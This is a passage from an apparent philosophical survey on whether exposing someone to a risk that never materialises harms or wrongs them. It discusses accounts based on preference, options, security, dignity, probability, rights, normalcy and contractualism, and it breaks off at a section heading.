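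Bowen agrees with Lazar that it matters whether people could easily have come to harm, and disagrees only about whether security is part of wellbeing. Being secure, in the relevant sense, means that one's wellbeing is protected. If security were part of wellbeing, it would have to include its own protection, and the definition would be circular. It seems Lazar could avoid this by defining security as the protection of the other things that make a life go well, such as health and friendship, and then adding security to the list. He would still need a reason for adding it, given that Target kept all the other things.

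Stephen John, a philosopher of public health, gives a different reason to think security is good for people. He argues that risk undermines their capacity to form reasonable plans. Jonathan Herington replies that people can enjoy the good of planning as long as they believe they are free from risk. Target believed this when she went to bed and when she got up, so she could plan as well as anyone.

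Herington's reply may be too quick for risks that last. Imagine a family who live for 20 years below a dam that could fail at any time. Believing it is sound, they build a house, start a business and raise children there, and the dam never fails. One could say that their plans were unreasonable because they rested on a false belief, and that this was bad for the family even though everything worked out. But the plans were unreasonable only in the sense that they might have gone wrong, and the family got the house and business they wanted. The argument also doesn't cover Target, who made no plans during the few seconds of Shooter's game, or babies, who, as Bowen points out, don't plan.

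### Dignity

Placani thinks that a reasonable victim of attempted murder would object to the attack on their life, and to the fact that somebody dared to make it. A survivor is unlikely to complain that they briefly lost the option of stepping safely to the left. This suggests that the attack deprives the victim of respect rather than options.

In one of Placani's examples, a daughter takes aim at her mother from a distance, intending to kill her, but a car blocks the daughter's view and the attempt fails. Placani argues that the mother is still worse off than before, because her daughter has made her a target and so denied her equal worth as a human being. People have an interest in dignity, that is, in being treated with the respect they are owed, and Placani counts it among Feinberg's welfare interests.

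Placani treats dignity as something that exists between people and depends on how they treat one another, because nobody could lose any of it if it were the worth that everyone has by being human. A person's standing in relation to others is part of their life, just as their body and their wealth are, so damage to it can make that life go worse. Placani admits that dignity is hard to define and doesn't offer a full account of it.

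This account handles the case of the person in a coma better than Oberdiek's does, because somebody who shoots at that person treats them as a target whether or not they can make choices. It also gives Placani an answer to Perry, who counted dignity among our core interests but denied that risks set back any of them. Placani objects that Perry assumed the conclusion by starting from the premise that no core interest was affected.

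Placani responds similarly to Hurd's charge of circularity, distinguishing the harm done by the act of risking from the harm that the act may lead to. The daughter has already harmed her mother by treating her as a target, and killing her would have been a separate harm. Because the two harms are different, it is not circular to say that the daughter does the first by risking the second.

Bowen objects that exposing someone to a risk is disrespectful because we have a duty not to do it, so the account can't use the disrespect to explain the duty. This is a good objection to the Harm View, which says that imposing a risk is wrong because it is harmful. But Placani doesn't need that view. She starts from the wrong of acting for the sake of harming someone and infers that the victim is also harmed. That would support only the weaker Risk Harm Thesis.

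The account also makes risk harm very unlike other harm. Bowen notes that a tree blown over by the wind can injure a person as badly as one that somebody drops on them. But the wind can't disrespect anyone, so on Placani's account only the act of dropping the tree could cause risk harm. Justified acts raise a similar problem. A person who fights off a murderous attacker harms the attacker without disrespecting them, so the attacker's injuries count as harm but the risk of those injuries doesn't.

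Placani could accept both results, since the harm she describes comes from how one person treats another, so we shouldn't expect the weather to cause it. But then it is doubtful that the risk itself does the harm. The insult might be just as great if the gun held a blank that the attacker had mistaken for a bullet, as in one of Rowe's cases.

Placani's argument may not even cover Roulette, because it applies to people who impose a risk in order to cause harm. Shooter may have wanted only the excitement of the game and been relieved when no bullet fired. In that case she was more like Martin, who put obstacles on the racetrack for fun. Placani thinks reckless and negligent risks can damage dignity too, but leaves open which ones do.

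### Being a harm and causing harm

The four accounts try to show that being at risk is bad in itself. Maheshwari distinguishes this from the claim that risks are harmful because of their effects, such as psychological distress. The philosopher Ben Bradley similarly distinguishes intrinsic from extrinsic harms, a distinction Zhou also uses. For instance, a noisy party next door is bad for a person because it gives them a headache, which is bad for them in itself.

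Maheshwari argues that we can't show that risk is harmful in itself by appealing to preferences or autonomy. Risks sometimes have harmful effects, and imposing them can be wrong for that reason, but only in a narrow range of cases. Maheshwari concludes that harm can't explain in general why it is wrong to impose pure risks.

Two cases that Maheshwari and Nyholm take from news reports illustrate such effects. In 2018, some residents of Chandler, Arizona, threw rocks at self-driving cars that Google was testing on their streets and slashed the cars' tyres. One of the cars had nearly hit a ten-year-old boy, and his father complained that he didn't want to be the company's "real-world mistake". In 2020, a cleaner at Citigroup worried that she might have caught the coronavirus at work and passed it on to her husband, who was already ill. She had not been infected. Maheshwari and Nyholm use these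 cases to argue that such risks are wrong because of the power some people have over others. But both cases also involve fear and worry, which are bad for people on almost any theory of wellbeing.

However, these effects come from what people believe, not directly from the risk. A false rumour of an infection could have worried the cleaner just as much, and a calmer person might not have worried at all. A risk can have bad effects on someone who never learns of it, but usually only because somebody else does. If a friend of Target's heard about the roulette and stopped visiting the house, Target might lose the friendship without knowing why.

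The accounts therefore disagree about who is harmed. The table applies them to four cases in which nobody exposed to the risk is hurt or finds out about it: Target, the people the drunk driver passed, a baby in Target's place, and a camper asleep below a boulder that has come loose naturally.

| What the harm consists in | Target | People on the road | Baby | Camper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An unsatisfied desire for safety | Yes, if the desire is of the right kind | Yes, on the same condition | Doubtful | Yes, on the same condition |
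| Fewer safe options | Doubtful | Perhaps, for a moment | No | Doubtful |
| Less security against harm from others | Yes | Yes | Perhaps | No |
| Less ability to plan | No, if believing one is safe is enough | No, on the same condition | No | No, on the same condition |
| An affront to dignity | Yes, if Shooter aimed to hurt her | Left open | Probably, on the same condition | No |
| Bad effects of the risk | Only if someone else finds out | Only if someone else finds out | Only if someone else finds out | Only if someone else finds out |

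Of these accounts, the preference view is the most promising way to defend the claim that risk itself is harmful, because it doesn't require an attacker and applies to people who are asleep. But it needs both the desire theory and an answer to Bowen's argument about means, and it still has difficulty with the baby. Bowen also objects that any view of this kind gives implausible totals when the injury does occur. And all of these accounts assume that Target was at risk, although the chamber was empty when Shooter pulled the trigger.

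## Does the answer depend on what probability is?

Anyone who could have looked inside Shooter's gun would have known that it wasn't going to fire. The one-in-six figure describes what someone who couldn't look inside should have expected. It is hard to see how that could make Target worse off. Perry developed a similar doubt into an argument that risk is never in itself a harm.

### If the future is already settled

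Perry argued in 1995 that if risk is a harm, it must be an objective probability, meaning one that doesn't depend on anyone's evidence. Suppose the evidence gives a 25% probability that an act will injure someone but, unknown to anyone, the real probability is zero. Perry thinks we would say that there had seemed to be a risk but there wasn't one, so it can't have harmed anybody. Handfield and Pisciotta set out the argument step by step in *Is the Risk–Liability Theory Compatible with Negligence Law?*

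Perry takes objective probabilities to be frequencies. In Shooter's game, for example, the gun fires in about one of every six rounds. But Shooter's round also belongs to a narrower class of rounds, those in which the bullet is in one of the other five chambers and the gun never fires. If determinism is true, so that the past and the laws of nature settle everything that happens, there is always a narrower class like this. In the narrowest class, the frequency of injury is either zero or one.

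The same reasoning applies to groups. Handfield and Pisciotta describe a careless defendant who exposes people to a chemical that raises their chance of cancer from 10% to 15%. Among 1,000 people, about 100 would have developed cancer anyway, and about 50 more will develop it because of the chemical. If determinism is true, the state of the world on the day of the exposure already settles who those 50 are, so the chemical is certain to give cancer to them and to no one else. The extra 5 percentage points describe the group as a whole, not the condition of anyone in it.

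Statisticians have the same difficulty. Dawid's *On Individual Risk* (2014) distinguishes "groupist" from "individualist" ways of understanding probability, surveys attempts to get from one to the other, and finds that the idea of individual risk remains "subtle and elusive".

### One person in two groups

Even someone who rejects determinism has to decide which group to count. In the Jotwell review of Oberdiek's book, the legal scholar Kenneth Simons discusses West Virginia coal miners, who belong both to the group of miners and to the larger group of people living in coal country. Suppose that one miner in 1,000 in a certain county dies in the mines each year, that miners make up a twentieth of the population, and that nobody else goes underground. A miner's yearly risk is then one in 1,000 if we count miners and one in 20,000 if we count residents. Both figures are accurate, and neither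 depends on what anybody believes. But if being at risk is a harm, the first figure makes that harm 20 times as large as the second does, for the same miner.

This is known as the reference class problem. Choosing the smaller group because it seems more relevant doesn't solve it, since there are even smaller groups, such as miners who don't pay attention or who have a health condition, and their figures will be different again.

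Perry thought there was "nothing magical about the particular reference class selected". In practice, we use the narrowest class for which we have reasonably good figures, so better research can change the answer. If scientists discovered that people with a certain gene never get cancer from the chemical, we would have to say that those people had not been at risk after all. Further discoveries could remove more people from the group, and if determinism is true, this could go on until only the 50 were left. Perry argues that whether someone suffered a harm shouldn't depend on how much anybody knows.

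In *Risk, Death and Harm* (2003), Adler concludes that imposing a risk in the frequency sense should be neither a tort nor a crime, at least if torts and crimes require harm.

According to an essay in the student law publication Lex Loci (2013), Finkelstein replies that Perry's division of the group matters only if outcome harms are the only harms that deserve compensation. On her view, exposure itself sets back a person's interests, so it is no objection that 950 of the people exposed to the chemical will never get cancer from it.

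This answer is inadequate because Perry does more than assume that people who stay healthy have suffered no harm. His argument also raises the question of what their exposure consists of. On the frequency reading, it consists of belonging to a group in which some people fall ill, and everybody belongs to many such groups with different rates of illness. Finkelstein can say that people would prefer not to be in a dangerous group, but she would still have to say which group determines how badly off they are.

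Perry's later argument about core and derived interests doesn't depend on what probability is, so it would apply even if every probability were a fact about the person exposed to the risk.

### A blank and a bingo machine

Rowe argues that risk can't be a harm on either a subjective or an objective reading, and gives a case for each. In the first, Russian Roulette Aggressor, Adam is enjoying the weather on a park bench. Beth, whom he hasn't noticed, has loaded a revolver with one round, which she reasonably believes is a bullet but is a blank. She aims at him, intending to kill him, and pulls the trigger.

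Beth thinks she has a one-in-six chance of killing Adam, but he would have been unhurt even if the gun had gone off. Rowe concludes that the risk existed only in Beth's mind, and that one person's belief can't by itself set back another's interests. He calls this the interference objection and directs it at Oberdiek's options account. Unlike a trap, which makes a path unsafe, Beth's mistake leaves the bench as safe as it was before.

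Orri Stefánsson (2024), in *How a pure risk of harm can itself be a harm*, points out that some of other people's mental states do seem to matter to us. For example, Adam might have a legitimate interest in Beth loving him. But if Beth's state of mind harms Adam, the harm more plausibly comes from her hostility than from her estimate of the odds. That would support Placani's account of dignity, not the claim that the risk itself does harm.

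One could also object that what the evidence supports doesn't depend on what anyone thinks. If Beth took the cartridge from a box labelled as live ammunition, her evidence supported a probability of one in six whether or not she worked it out. But different people have different evidence. Suppose Beth's brother had secretly replaced the bullet with a blank. The probability was one in six on Beth's evidence and zero on his. Adam can't have been both harmed and unharmed by the same pull of the trigger, and nothing about his own situation shows whose evidence to use.

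Rowe's other case, Deadly Bingo, is meant to show that objective risks don't harm people either. Beth points a gun at Adam and connects it to a lottery machine with 20 balls. The gun will fire if ball 13 comes up. Adam again doesn't know this is happening. Beth starts the machine, and a different ball comes up.

If the risk harmed Adam, it must have done so at a particular time, and Rowe considers three. It can't have been when Beth set up the machine, because the machine wasn't running and there was no risk yet. It can't have been when the ball came out, because the result was settled by then. That leaves the time when the machine was running. Rowe compares this to spinning the cylinder of a revolver that holds one live bullet and then pulling the trigger. By the same reasoning, Target was at risk only while the cylinder was turning. If Shooter spun it in the corridor, the risk was over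 before she came into the room.

The remaining possibility is that the harm began when Beth pressed the start button. Rowe argues against this by imagining a perfect predictor who knows all the relevant causes and can tell that ball 13 won't come up. Suppose a guardian who looks after Adam's interests learns of the prediction. It would be rational for the guardian to pay something to spare Adam a harm, but the guardian would pay nothing to have the machine switched off. Rowe concludes that the risk itself was not a harm.

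The guardian can care about more than physical injuries. They might well pay to prevent a secret betrayal that Adam would never discover, so the test allows for harms that people don't notice. A defender of risk harm could reply that real people can't predict perfectly. But then the harm would depend on our ignorance, and Rowe thinks this makes it a subjective risk again.

### As real as temperature

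Stefánsson thinks Rowe's objections succeed if probability is a matter of belief or frequency, but fail on another understanding of objective probability. Following the philosopher Richard Bradley, Stefánsson takes an event's objective probability to be how strongly an ideal reasoner would expect it after learning as much as possible about the relevant facts.

No such reasoner needs to exist. The facts determine what the reasoner would believe, so this kind of probability doesn't depend on anyone's state of mind. Stefánsson compares it to temperature. If it gets hot enough outside, running becomes unsafe, whether or not the runner has looked at a thermometer. In the same way, a person's risk of a heart attack could set back their interest in safety without their knowing.

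On this reading, Beth harms Adam as soon as she presses the button, if pressing it makes it objectively possible for ball 13 to come up. If a perfect predictor can rule out ball 13, the ideal reasoner can too, so the probability is zero. Stefánsson accepts that Adam faced no risk in that case. The guardian was right to pay nothing, but the case no longer shows that a real risk is harmless.

This is a good answer to Rowe, but it leaves few, perhaps no, pure risks in a deterministic world. A pure risk requires a nonzero probability of an injury that doesn't occur. If perfect prediction is possible, the ideal reasoner will give every such injury a probability of zero, so pure risks don't exist. Stefánsson's example is a woman with a heart condition that severe stress could make fatal. She never experiences that much stress and never learns of the condition. Someone who could predict her whole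 life would know this in advance, and would have to say that she was never at risk.

Stefánsson nevertheless maintains that the account works whether or not determinism is true. That requires perfect prediction to be impossible even in some deterministic worlds. This is plausible for lottery balls, since a tiny difference in how they start can change which one comes out. But if "possible" means possible with current instruments, a better camera could eliminate Adam's risk, and Perry's complaint about the state of our knowledge applies again. If it means possible for any reasoner that the laws of nature allow, better instruments wouldn't change the limit, and Adam might still face some risk. But Target would still have faced none when Shooter pulled the trigger, because looking is enough to find out that a chamber is empty.

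The comparison with temperature shows that risk could be real enough to harm someone, but not that risk is bad for people. So Stefánsson's appeal to an interest in safety still needs support from something like the preference or options accounts.

In a footnote, Stefánsson suggests that "Humean chances" would also answer Rowe. These are, roughly, the probabilities in the best overall summary of how things behave. On this view, a lottery machine could have a one-in-20 chance of producing ball 13 even if the past had already settled each draw. A deterministic world would then still contain plenty of pure risks. But Rowe's guardian case seems to become a problem again, because the guardian could know both that the chance was one in 20 and that ball 13 wasn't coming, and would still have no reason to pay.

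Risk harm is easier to defend if the world is not deterministic. Suppose Beth's gun will fire if a certain atom decays within the next minute, which has a one in 20 chance of happening. Suppose too that nothing in the past settles whether it will. Then nobody could predict the result, however much they knew, and no narrower group would show that Adam was safe all along, so the chance belongs to his own situation. Stefánsson notes that Rowe's argument may not make much sense for cases like this.

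Even here, if the atom didn't decay, it doesn't follow that Adam was harmed. A guardian would certainly pay to disconnect the gun beforehand, but only because Adam might die. They needn't think that the minute of danger was bad for him in itself. Rowe's test can therefore count against risk harm, but passing it doesn't prove that risk harm exists.

### Describing a risk fairly

Oberdiek rejects purely subjective and purely objective readings of risk for a different reason. According to Simons's review, he wants an account of risk that people can use to decide how to act. If risk were whatever a person believed it to be, we couldn't fault someone who ignored clear evidence of danger. If risk were a frequency, people wouldn't know which group's frequency to use.

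Oberdiek calls his solution "epistemic contractualism". In his view, people have a moral duty to describe the risks they impose in terms they could justify to others, including those exposed. They must take reasonable care to find out the facts and rely on what a reasonable person would conclude from the evidence. They must also give a risk its "gravest characterization", so the owner of the mine should use the figure of one in 1,000 and not make the danger look smaller by including residents who never go underground.

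Simons agrees that a reasonable person's view of the evidence is a good middle way, but doubts that the rule about the gravest description settles enough. It isn't clear whether the owner must use the still higher figure for inattentive miners, or for miners who choose not to wear safety equipment. Always favouring the person exposed may also be too strict, because many people both impose and bear risks. Someone who drives to work and walks to lunch, for example, does both in the same day.

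Oberdiek's rule is sensible guidance for the mine owner but less helpful for deciding whether the miner was harmed. It selects a probability based on what the owner owes the miner, so that probability can't then explain why the owner owes it. The rule also fits awkwardly with Oberdiek's own claim that risks harm people by removing options. A hidden trap closes a path even if nobody had any reason to suspect it was there, so the walker's loss of that option depends on the trap, not on the evidence.

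Evidence is the right basis for judging conduct, though. Handfield and Pisciotta point out that negligence law doesn't hold people liable for accidents that nobody could have foreseen, although the same kind of accident may lead to liability once the danger is known. But defendants can't escape liability by calculating the odds absurdly badly.

Burri (2022), in *Conceptualising morally permissible risk imposition without quantified individual risks*, reaches a similar view. She takes the relevant probability to be the degree of belief that a conscientious person with a good grasp of statistics would have, given the evidence. A frequency is unsuitable because it can be correct even if nobody has collected the figures, and then we can't use it to judge whether someone acted well on what they knew.

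Burri also shows how rarely the evidence supports an exact number. In her example, the owner of a pit bull wants to know how dangerous it is to walk the dog. The owner starts with the national accident rate, then multiplies it by ten because of the breed and by two because the area is crowded. The owner then divides by five for being experienced, by two because the dog is good-natured, and by two again because it is usually on a leash. These adjustments cancel out, leaving the national average, but the owner had no good evidence for any of them. Burri thinks an ideal reasoner would often decline to give a figure.

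If the risk were a harm, this would mean that the harm often had no definite size. This matters less for judging conduct, which we can often do without an exact figure. Burri describes an experienced owner named Lisa who walks a friendly Labrador in the countryside, always on a leash. Each of these details makes an accident less likely than average, so if average dog-walking is acceptable, hers is too.

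The readings give different probabilities that Beth was about to shoot Adam. The table assumes that nobody was hurt in any of the cases.

| Reading of probability | Gun with a blank | Deadly Bingo, if perfect prediction is possible | Gun connected to an atom |
|---|---|---|---|
| What Beth believes | 1 in 6 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 20 |
| What the evidence supports | 1 in 6 for Beth, 0 for her brother | 1 in 20 for Beth, 0 for the predictor | 1 in 20 |
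| Frequency in a group | About 1 in 6, or 0, depending on the group | 1 in 20, or 0, depending on the group | 1 in 20 |
| What an ideal reasoner would believe | 0 | 0 | 1 in 20 |

A risk can be a harm in itself only if it is a fact about the person exposed. The ideal reasoner's probability meets this condition, and so does a chance that nothing in the past has settled. Probabilities based on belief or evidence don't meet it, because they depend on what somebody thinks or knows. Nor do frequencies, because they depend on which group the person is counted in. Evidence is the right basis for judging conduct, and frequencies are useful mainly as part of that evidence. As Rowe notes, people usually can't tell what objective risk they are imposing, so the interpretations of probability that best allow risk to be a harm are of little use to someone deciding whether to drive home.

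## If a risk is not a harm, why can imposing it be wrong?

Suppose Perry and Rowe are right and Shooter's game did Target no harm. Most people would still say Shooter wronged her, but they would have to explain the wrong without pointing to anything she lost. Some philosophers appeal to her rights, others to what Shooter could justify to her, and others to the power Shooter had over her. Heidi Hurd, however, denies that Shooter wronged her.

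### Hurd's denial

Hurd argued in 1996 that it is circular to count the risk of a wrong as itself a wrong. In *Nonreciprocal Risk Imposition, Unjust Enrichment, and the Foundations of Tort Law*, Hurd (2003) adds a simpler argument about a pedestrian who walks under a heavy safe that someone has hung over the pavement. The safe doesn't fall, and the pedestrian never finds out it was there. Hurd can't see how the pedestrian's life has gone any worse, and she thinks the best theory of wrongdoing follows the maxim "No harm, no foul."

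The owner of the safe can still be to blame. Hurd separates wrongdoing, which is about the act, from culpability, which is about how far the person deserves blame. Someone who takes risks with other people's lives can be culpable, and the criminal law may punish them for that alone, as it does with reckless driving. She admits that her sense of "wrongdoing" is narrower than the ordinary one. So Hurd can agree that Shooter belongs in prison, but she denies that Target has a complaint of her own.

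That is hard to accept, because if Shooter confessed, Shooter would owe Target an apology but would not owe one to a stranger in the next street. Hurd could say that the apology is for Shooter's attitude towards Target. But that would mean Shooter owed Target a better attitude, and failing to show it looks like a wrong without a harm.

The circularity argument is also weaker than it looks. It would succeed if we could identify wrongs only by asking whether they risked other wrongs. But we know that killing is wrong without considering risk, and we can then add that it is wrong to risk killing someone. There is no circle, because the wrongness of risking a death depends on the wrongness of killing and not the reverse.

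Maheshwari (2024), in *A unificationist approach to wrongful pure risking*, argues that risking killing someone is wrong, even if nobody dies, because killing is wrong. Most writers instead look for something bad about a risk apart from the injury it might lead to, such as a loss of options. Maheshwari's view fits what people usually say about why Shooter shouldn't have played, which is that Target could have died. It also explains why risking killing a person is worse than risking bruising them.

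Another advantage of the account is that it works whether or not the future was already settled. Parr and Slavny (2019), in *What's Wrong with Risk*, object that accounts based on harm or autonomy can't explain why pure risks are wrong in a deterministic world. Their own account traces the wrong to whatever features make killing wrong, while Maheshwari traces it to the general fact that killing is wrong, so neither account requires Target to have lost anything.

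In *Negligence Without Harm*, Adar and Perry (2023) reject Hurd's conclusion for careless acts too. They argue that exposing another person to a foreseeable and unreasonable risk wrongs that person whatever happens next. (This is a different Perry from the one who denies that risk is a harm.)

The word "unreasonable" matters because almost everything people do has some chance of killing somebody. Maheshwari claims only that imposing a risk is wrong other things being equal, and accepts that the benefits of driving to work can outweigh the risk. We still need a way to tell which risks people may impose.

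### A right not to be put at risk

In *Rights, Explanation, and Risks* (1997), David McCarthy proposes that people have a right that others not impose risks of harm on them. If Target has this right, Shooter wronged her by infringing it. In *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, Smith (2024) lists some signs that a game like Shooter's infringes a right: no amount of fun could justify it, a bystander may use force to stop it, and the state may punish it.

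Judith Jarvis Thomson had doubts about such a right. In *The Realm of Rights* (1990), she considered both a right against all risks of harm and a right against high risks only.

The first seems to forbid ordinary activities. Robert Nozick faced this difficulty in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), where his examples included mining, running trains and driving. Smith's example is making toast, which has perhaps a one in several billion chance of starting a fire that kills a neighbour. If the neighbour has a right against every risk, and nobody may ever infringe a right, then nobody may make toast. Philosophers call this the problem of paralysis. Holm (2016), in *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis*, concludes that the problem seems fatal to the right unless someone can explain how much risk is too much.

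### Setting a threshold

The obvious fix is to limit the right so that it covers only risks above a certain level, say one in 500,000. That would allow making toast but not ordinary Russian roulette.

But Smith describes a version of the game in which the risk is below the threshold. A player takes 100,000 revolvers, puts one bullet in one of them, picks a revolver at random, spins the cylinder and fires at a sleeping person. With six chambers in each gun, the chance of killing the sleeper is one in 600,000. According to the threshold view, the player hasn't infringed the sleeper's right. Yet we would still think it wrong to play this game for fun, and would allow someone to stop it by force.

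Small risks can also add up. If someone exposes you to a one-in-a-million chance of death 100,000 times, your total chance of dying is about 9.5%. But each act is below the threshold, so a right that applies to each act separately would never be violated.

Risks also add up across people. Smith discusses McCarthy's example of a man who wants to get rid of a toxic chemical. If he dumps it in a pond he shares with one neighbour, the neighbour has a one in 1,000 chance of exposure to a harmful amount. If he dumps it in a river, each of a million people downstream has a one-in-a-million chance. Assuming these chances are independent, the probability of harming at least one person downstream is 1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000, or about 63%. With a threshold of one in 500,000, using the pond infringes the neighbour's right, while using the river infringes nobody's. The threshold therefore favours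 using the river, although doing so is over 600 times as likely to harm someone.

The same problem would arise at a lower threshold if there were more revolvers or more people downstream, and a low enough threshold would again forbid making toast.

### Allowing the risk and paying for it

McCarthy keeps the right against every risk but denies that rights are absolute. Suppose you fall ill and can save your life only by taking some of a neighbour's medicine without asking. Taking it infringes the neighbour's property right but seems permissible. McCarthy thinks we may likewise impose a risk if the reasons for doing so sufficiently outweigh the burden on the person exposed.

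This gives a better answer about the river, since dumping the chemical there would infringe a million people's rights rather than one person's. But we would also have to consider how serious each infringement was. If each person downstream faced a one-in-a-trillion chance of harm, there would still be a million infringements, but dumping the chemical in the river would be much safer than dumping it in the pond.

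Some of the reasons that justify infringing a right against risk would have to be extremely minor. Someone makes toast because they would like some, and it is odd to think that this could outweigh another person's rights. Critics call this the "cheapening of rights". McCarthy could reply that a one-in-a-billion risk is a very small burden, so very little is needed to outweigh it. That seems fair, but then calling the risk a rights infringement adds little to saying that it is small and the toast is worth it.

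Holm considers a version on which people may infringe the right but then owe compensation, which might make the right count for more. If they owe it for every risk, the sums are absurd. Even if we valued a death at $10 million, a one-in-a-billion chance of it would come to one cent, which people would owe each neighbour every time they made toast. If they owe it only when someone gets hurt, Target gets nothing. And if payment were enough to make a risk permissible, Shooter could play roulette with anyone by paying them the right amount.

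McCarthy's view also has to distinguish making toast from playing the game with 100,000 revolvers, since both infringe a right against every risk. Following a suggestion of Thomson's, he points to intentions. The roulette player means to impose a risk of death, and the person making toast doesn't.

Smith tests this by switching the intentions. Suppose a man's toaster is broken, and someone offers him toast if he plays the game on his neighbour. He wants only the toast, but playing for that reason is hardly any better. Suppose another man doesn't like toast and uses his toaster only because it puts his neighbour at a tiny risk. This is nasty, but the neighbour wouldn't be justified in breaking his fingers to stop him. So intentions can't explain most of the difference.

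### A fair exchange of risks

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson starts from the idea that people have a right not to be exposed to risk, and asks when others may override that right. According to Maheshwari and Nyholm, his answer is that others may expose someone to a risk if and only if the risk is part of a wider social practice that makes that person better off.

This deals with the problem cases better than a threshold does. A careful driver puts pedestrians at risk, but they benefit from driving too, since most of them also travel by road and all of them may need an ambulance. John can't defend his drunken drive this way, because a system that let people drive drunk would make nearly everyone worse off. Sleepers don't benefit from a practice of Russian roulette, however many revolvers it involves. The people downstream gain nothing from the dumping either, so neither their number nor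 the tiny risk to each person excuses it.

It is less clear what counts as one system. Suppose a family live under a flight path and never fly. They get little from the airport but a good deal from modern transport as a whole. Whether they have a complaint depends on which system we consider, and Hansson's criterion doesn't seem to specify which one to use.

The legal scholar George Fletcher proposed a related test in 1972. He thought people should be liable when they injure someone by imposing a risk which that person doesn't impose on them in return. An aircraft owner is therefore liable for damage on the ground, because homeowners pose no danger to aircraft, but not for collisions between aircraft.

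Hurd objects that we can't compare risks in this way. To tell whether a pit bull's owner imposes more risk than the neighbour with a goldfish, we would have to count everything else the neighbour owns, such as a tractor that could roll or a pond that could flood. We would also have to decide which risks are of the same kind. If one person keeps an ocelot, which pounces from high places, and another hangs safes over the pavement, we could say that both impose "risks from above".

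These objections are more damaging to Fletcher than to Hansson, because Hansson asks only whether people do better with an arrangement than without it, not whether the risks match. But an arrangement can benefit everyone and still be unfair. A factory's owners might make millions from a process that endangers the whole town, while the residents get slightly cheaper paint. The residents gain on balance, but they could reasonably ask for a better deal.

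### Would the accident need explaining?

Smith thinks the right against high risks fails because philosophers assume that the size of a risk is always its probability. He suggests that we also think of risk in terms of what would be normal.

In the game with 100,000 revolvers, the bullet has to be somewhere, and it would be just as normal for it to be in the chamber that fires as in any other. If the sleeper died, nobody would need a special explanation, just as nobody needs one when a particular set of lottery numbers comes up. But if a toast fire killed someone, we would want to know what was wrong with the toaster, what caught fire and why nobody put it out.

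Smith makes this more exact by ranking possible situations from most to least normal, starting at zero. The abnormality of a harm is the gap in rank between the most normal situations in which the act causes it and the most normal situations in which the act takes place. The smaller the gap, the greater the risk. For roulette the gap is zero, however many revolvers there are, so the risk is as high as it can be, while for toast the gap is large. Smith proposes that we have a right that others not impose a risk of harm on us when the harm's abnormality is below a certain threshold.

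This separates toast from roulette, which no probability threshold can do. But the two measures give very different results for some versions of the chemical case. Suppose the land along the river is private and behind a high fence, and trespassers face prosecution. Suppose also that the chemical is more dangerous to anyone who reaches the water, so each person's chance of harm is still one in a million. If someone downstream were poisoned, we would have to explain why they had climbed the fence. The neighbour, by contrast, uses the pond as usual, and on some ordinary days would take in a harmful amount.

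Using the river has a 63% chance of hurting someone, compared with 0.1% for the pond. But the pond is worse in terms of normalcy, because poisoning the neighbour would be a normal result of using it, while poisoning anyone downstream would be abnormal. If the abnormality is above the threshold, dumping the chemical in the river infringes nobody's rights, and Smith accepts that, other things being equal, the man should choose the river.

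Smith knows that some people will reject this, and it is hard to believe, because the man would be choosing an act that will probably poison somebody over one that almost certainly won't. Smith replies that only a right against every risk would make the river worse in all versions of the case. He also mentions that we could have two rights, one based on probability and one on normalcy, but that doesn't help here. With a threshold of one in 500,000, the risk to each person downstream is too small to infringe the first right and too abnormal to infringe the second.

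Smith tentatively connects normalcy with responsibility. If making toast starts a fatal fire, part of the cause is something the cook didn't know about or control, such as bad wiring, so the cook isn't fully responsible. This explanation works less well for the river case, because although the man doesn't control the trespassers, he could work out that one of them will probably get hurt.

How we describe the act also matters. If Sally hits a child while "driving home", the accident needs an explanation, which is that she was drunk. If we describe her as "driving home drunk", it needs much less explaining. Smith acknowledges that it can be hard to decide how much to include in the description, just as it is hard to decide which group to count the coal miner in, although for roulette and toast the answer seems clear enough.

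Normalcy is therefore a useful supplement to probability. It explains why extra revolvers don't make Shooter's game acceptable, but we shouldn't use it to decide what to do when an abnormal accident is also likely.

### What could we justify to each person?

Contractualists think an act is wrong if we couldn't justify it to everyone it affects. They usually compare people's complaints one at a time, so many small complaints don't add up to outweigh a large one.

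The philosopher Rahul Kumar applies this approach to a drunk driver. As Maheshwari and Nyholm explain, Kumar thinks a pedestrian is entitled to expect people to drive in a way that keeps the risk within acceptable limits. A drunk driver who violates this expectation endangers the pedestrian's life and wrongs them, even if nothing happens and the pedestrian never notices.

The acceptable limits depend on how strong a complaint a risk gives someone. There are two main views. On the ex ante view, which Johann Frick defends in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015), we discount a complaint by how unlikely the harm is. On the ex post view, we consider the complaint of whoever ends up hurt, even if nobody knows yet who that will be.

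A vaccine case shows how much they can differ. Suppose a virus will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated, and there is time to make only one of two vaccines. The first saves every child but leaves each with a permanent limp. The second gives each child an independent one in 100,000 chance of dying but otherwise protects them completely.

Before anyone is vaccinated, every child has better prospects with the second vaccine. A parent with one child would probably accept a one in 100,000 chance of the child's death to spare the child a lifelong limp. The complaint against the first vaccine is a certain limp, and the complaint against the second is a death, discounted to almost nothing because it is so unlikely. So on the ex ante view, we should choose the second vaccine.

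However, about ten of the million children will then die, and the chance that none will is only about one in 22,000. Each child who dies could have lived with a limp. A child who dies has a much stronger complaint than a child who limps, and the ex post view doesn't add the smaller complaints together, so it chooses the first vaccine, which leaves a million children with a limp to save about ten lives.

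The ex ante verdict seems better here, because we could defend the second vaccine to every parent in terms of their own child's interests. The ex post view may also bring back the paralysis problem. Air travel will almost certainly kill some people eventually, and no traveller's convenience matters as much as a life. T. M. Scanlon, who developed contractualism in *What We Owe to Each Other*, tried to avoid this problem by noting that people who benefit from a risky activity can object to excessive precautions. But it is hard to see how their objections could outweigh a death if we compare complaints one at a time.

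The ex ante view has its own problem, because its verdict can depend on whether we know who would die. Suppose a cheap test would show which ten children would die from the second vaccine. If we run the test, those children have undiscounted complaints, and on this view we should make the first vaccine. If we don't run it, we should make the second, even though the same number of children would die from the second vaccine in either case. One can reply that we couldn't justify to the parents our refusal to run a cheap test, but the verdict would still change if the test were impossible.

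Smith adds that the ex ante view has trouble with the game involving 100,000 revolvers because it measures risk by probability. It also has trouble with the river, where each person downstream has a complaint a thousandth as strong as the neighbour's. If we look only for the strongest complaint, we should poison the river. The view works well for the vaccine because everyone exposed to the risk also stands to gain from it, as Hansson requires, whereas the people downstream stand to gain nothing.

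### At another person's mercy

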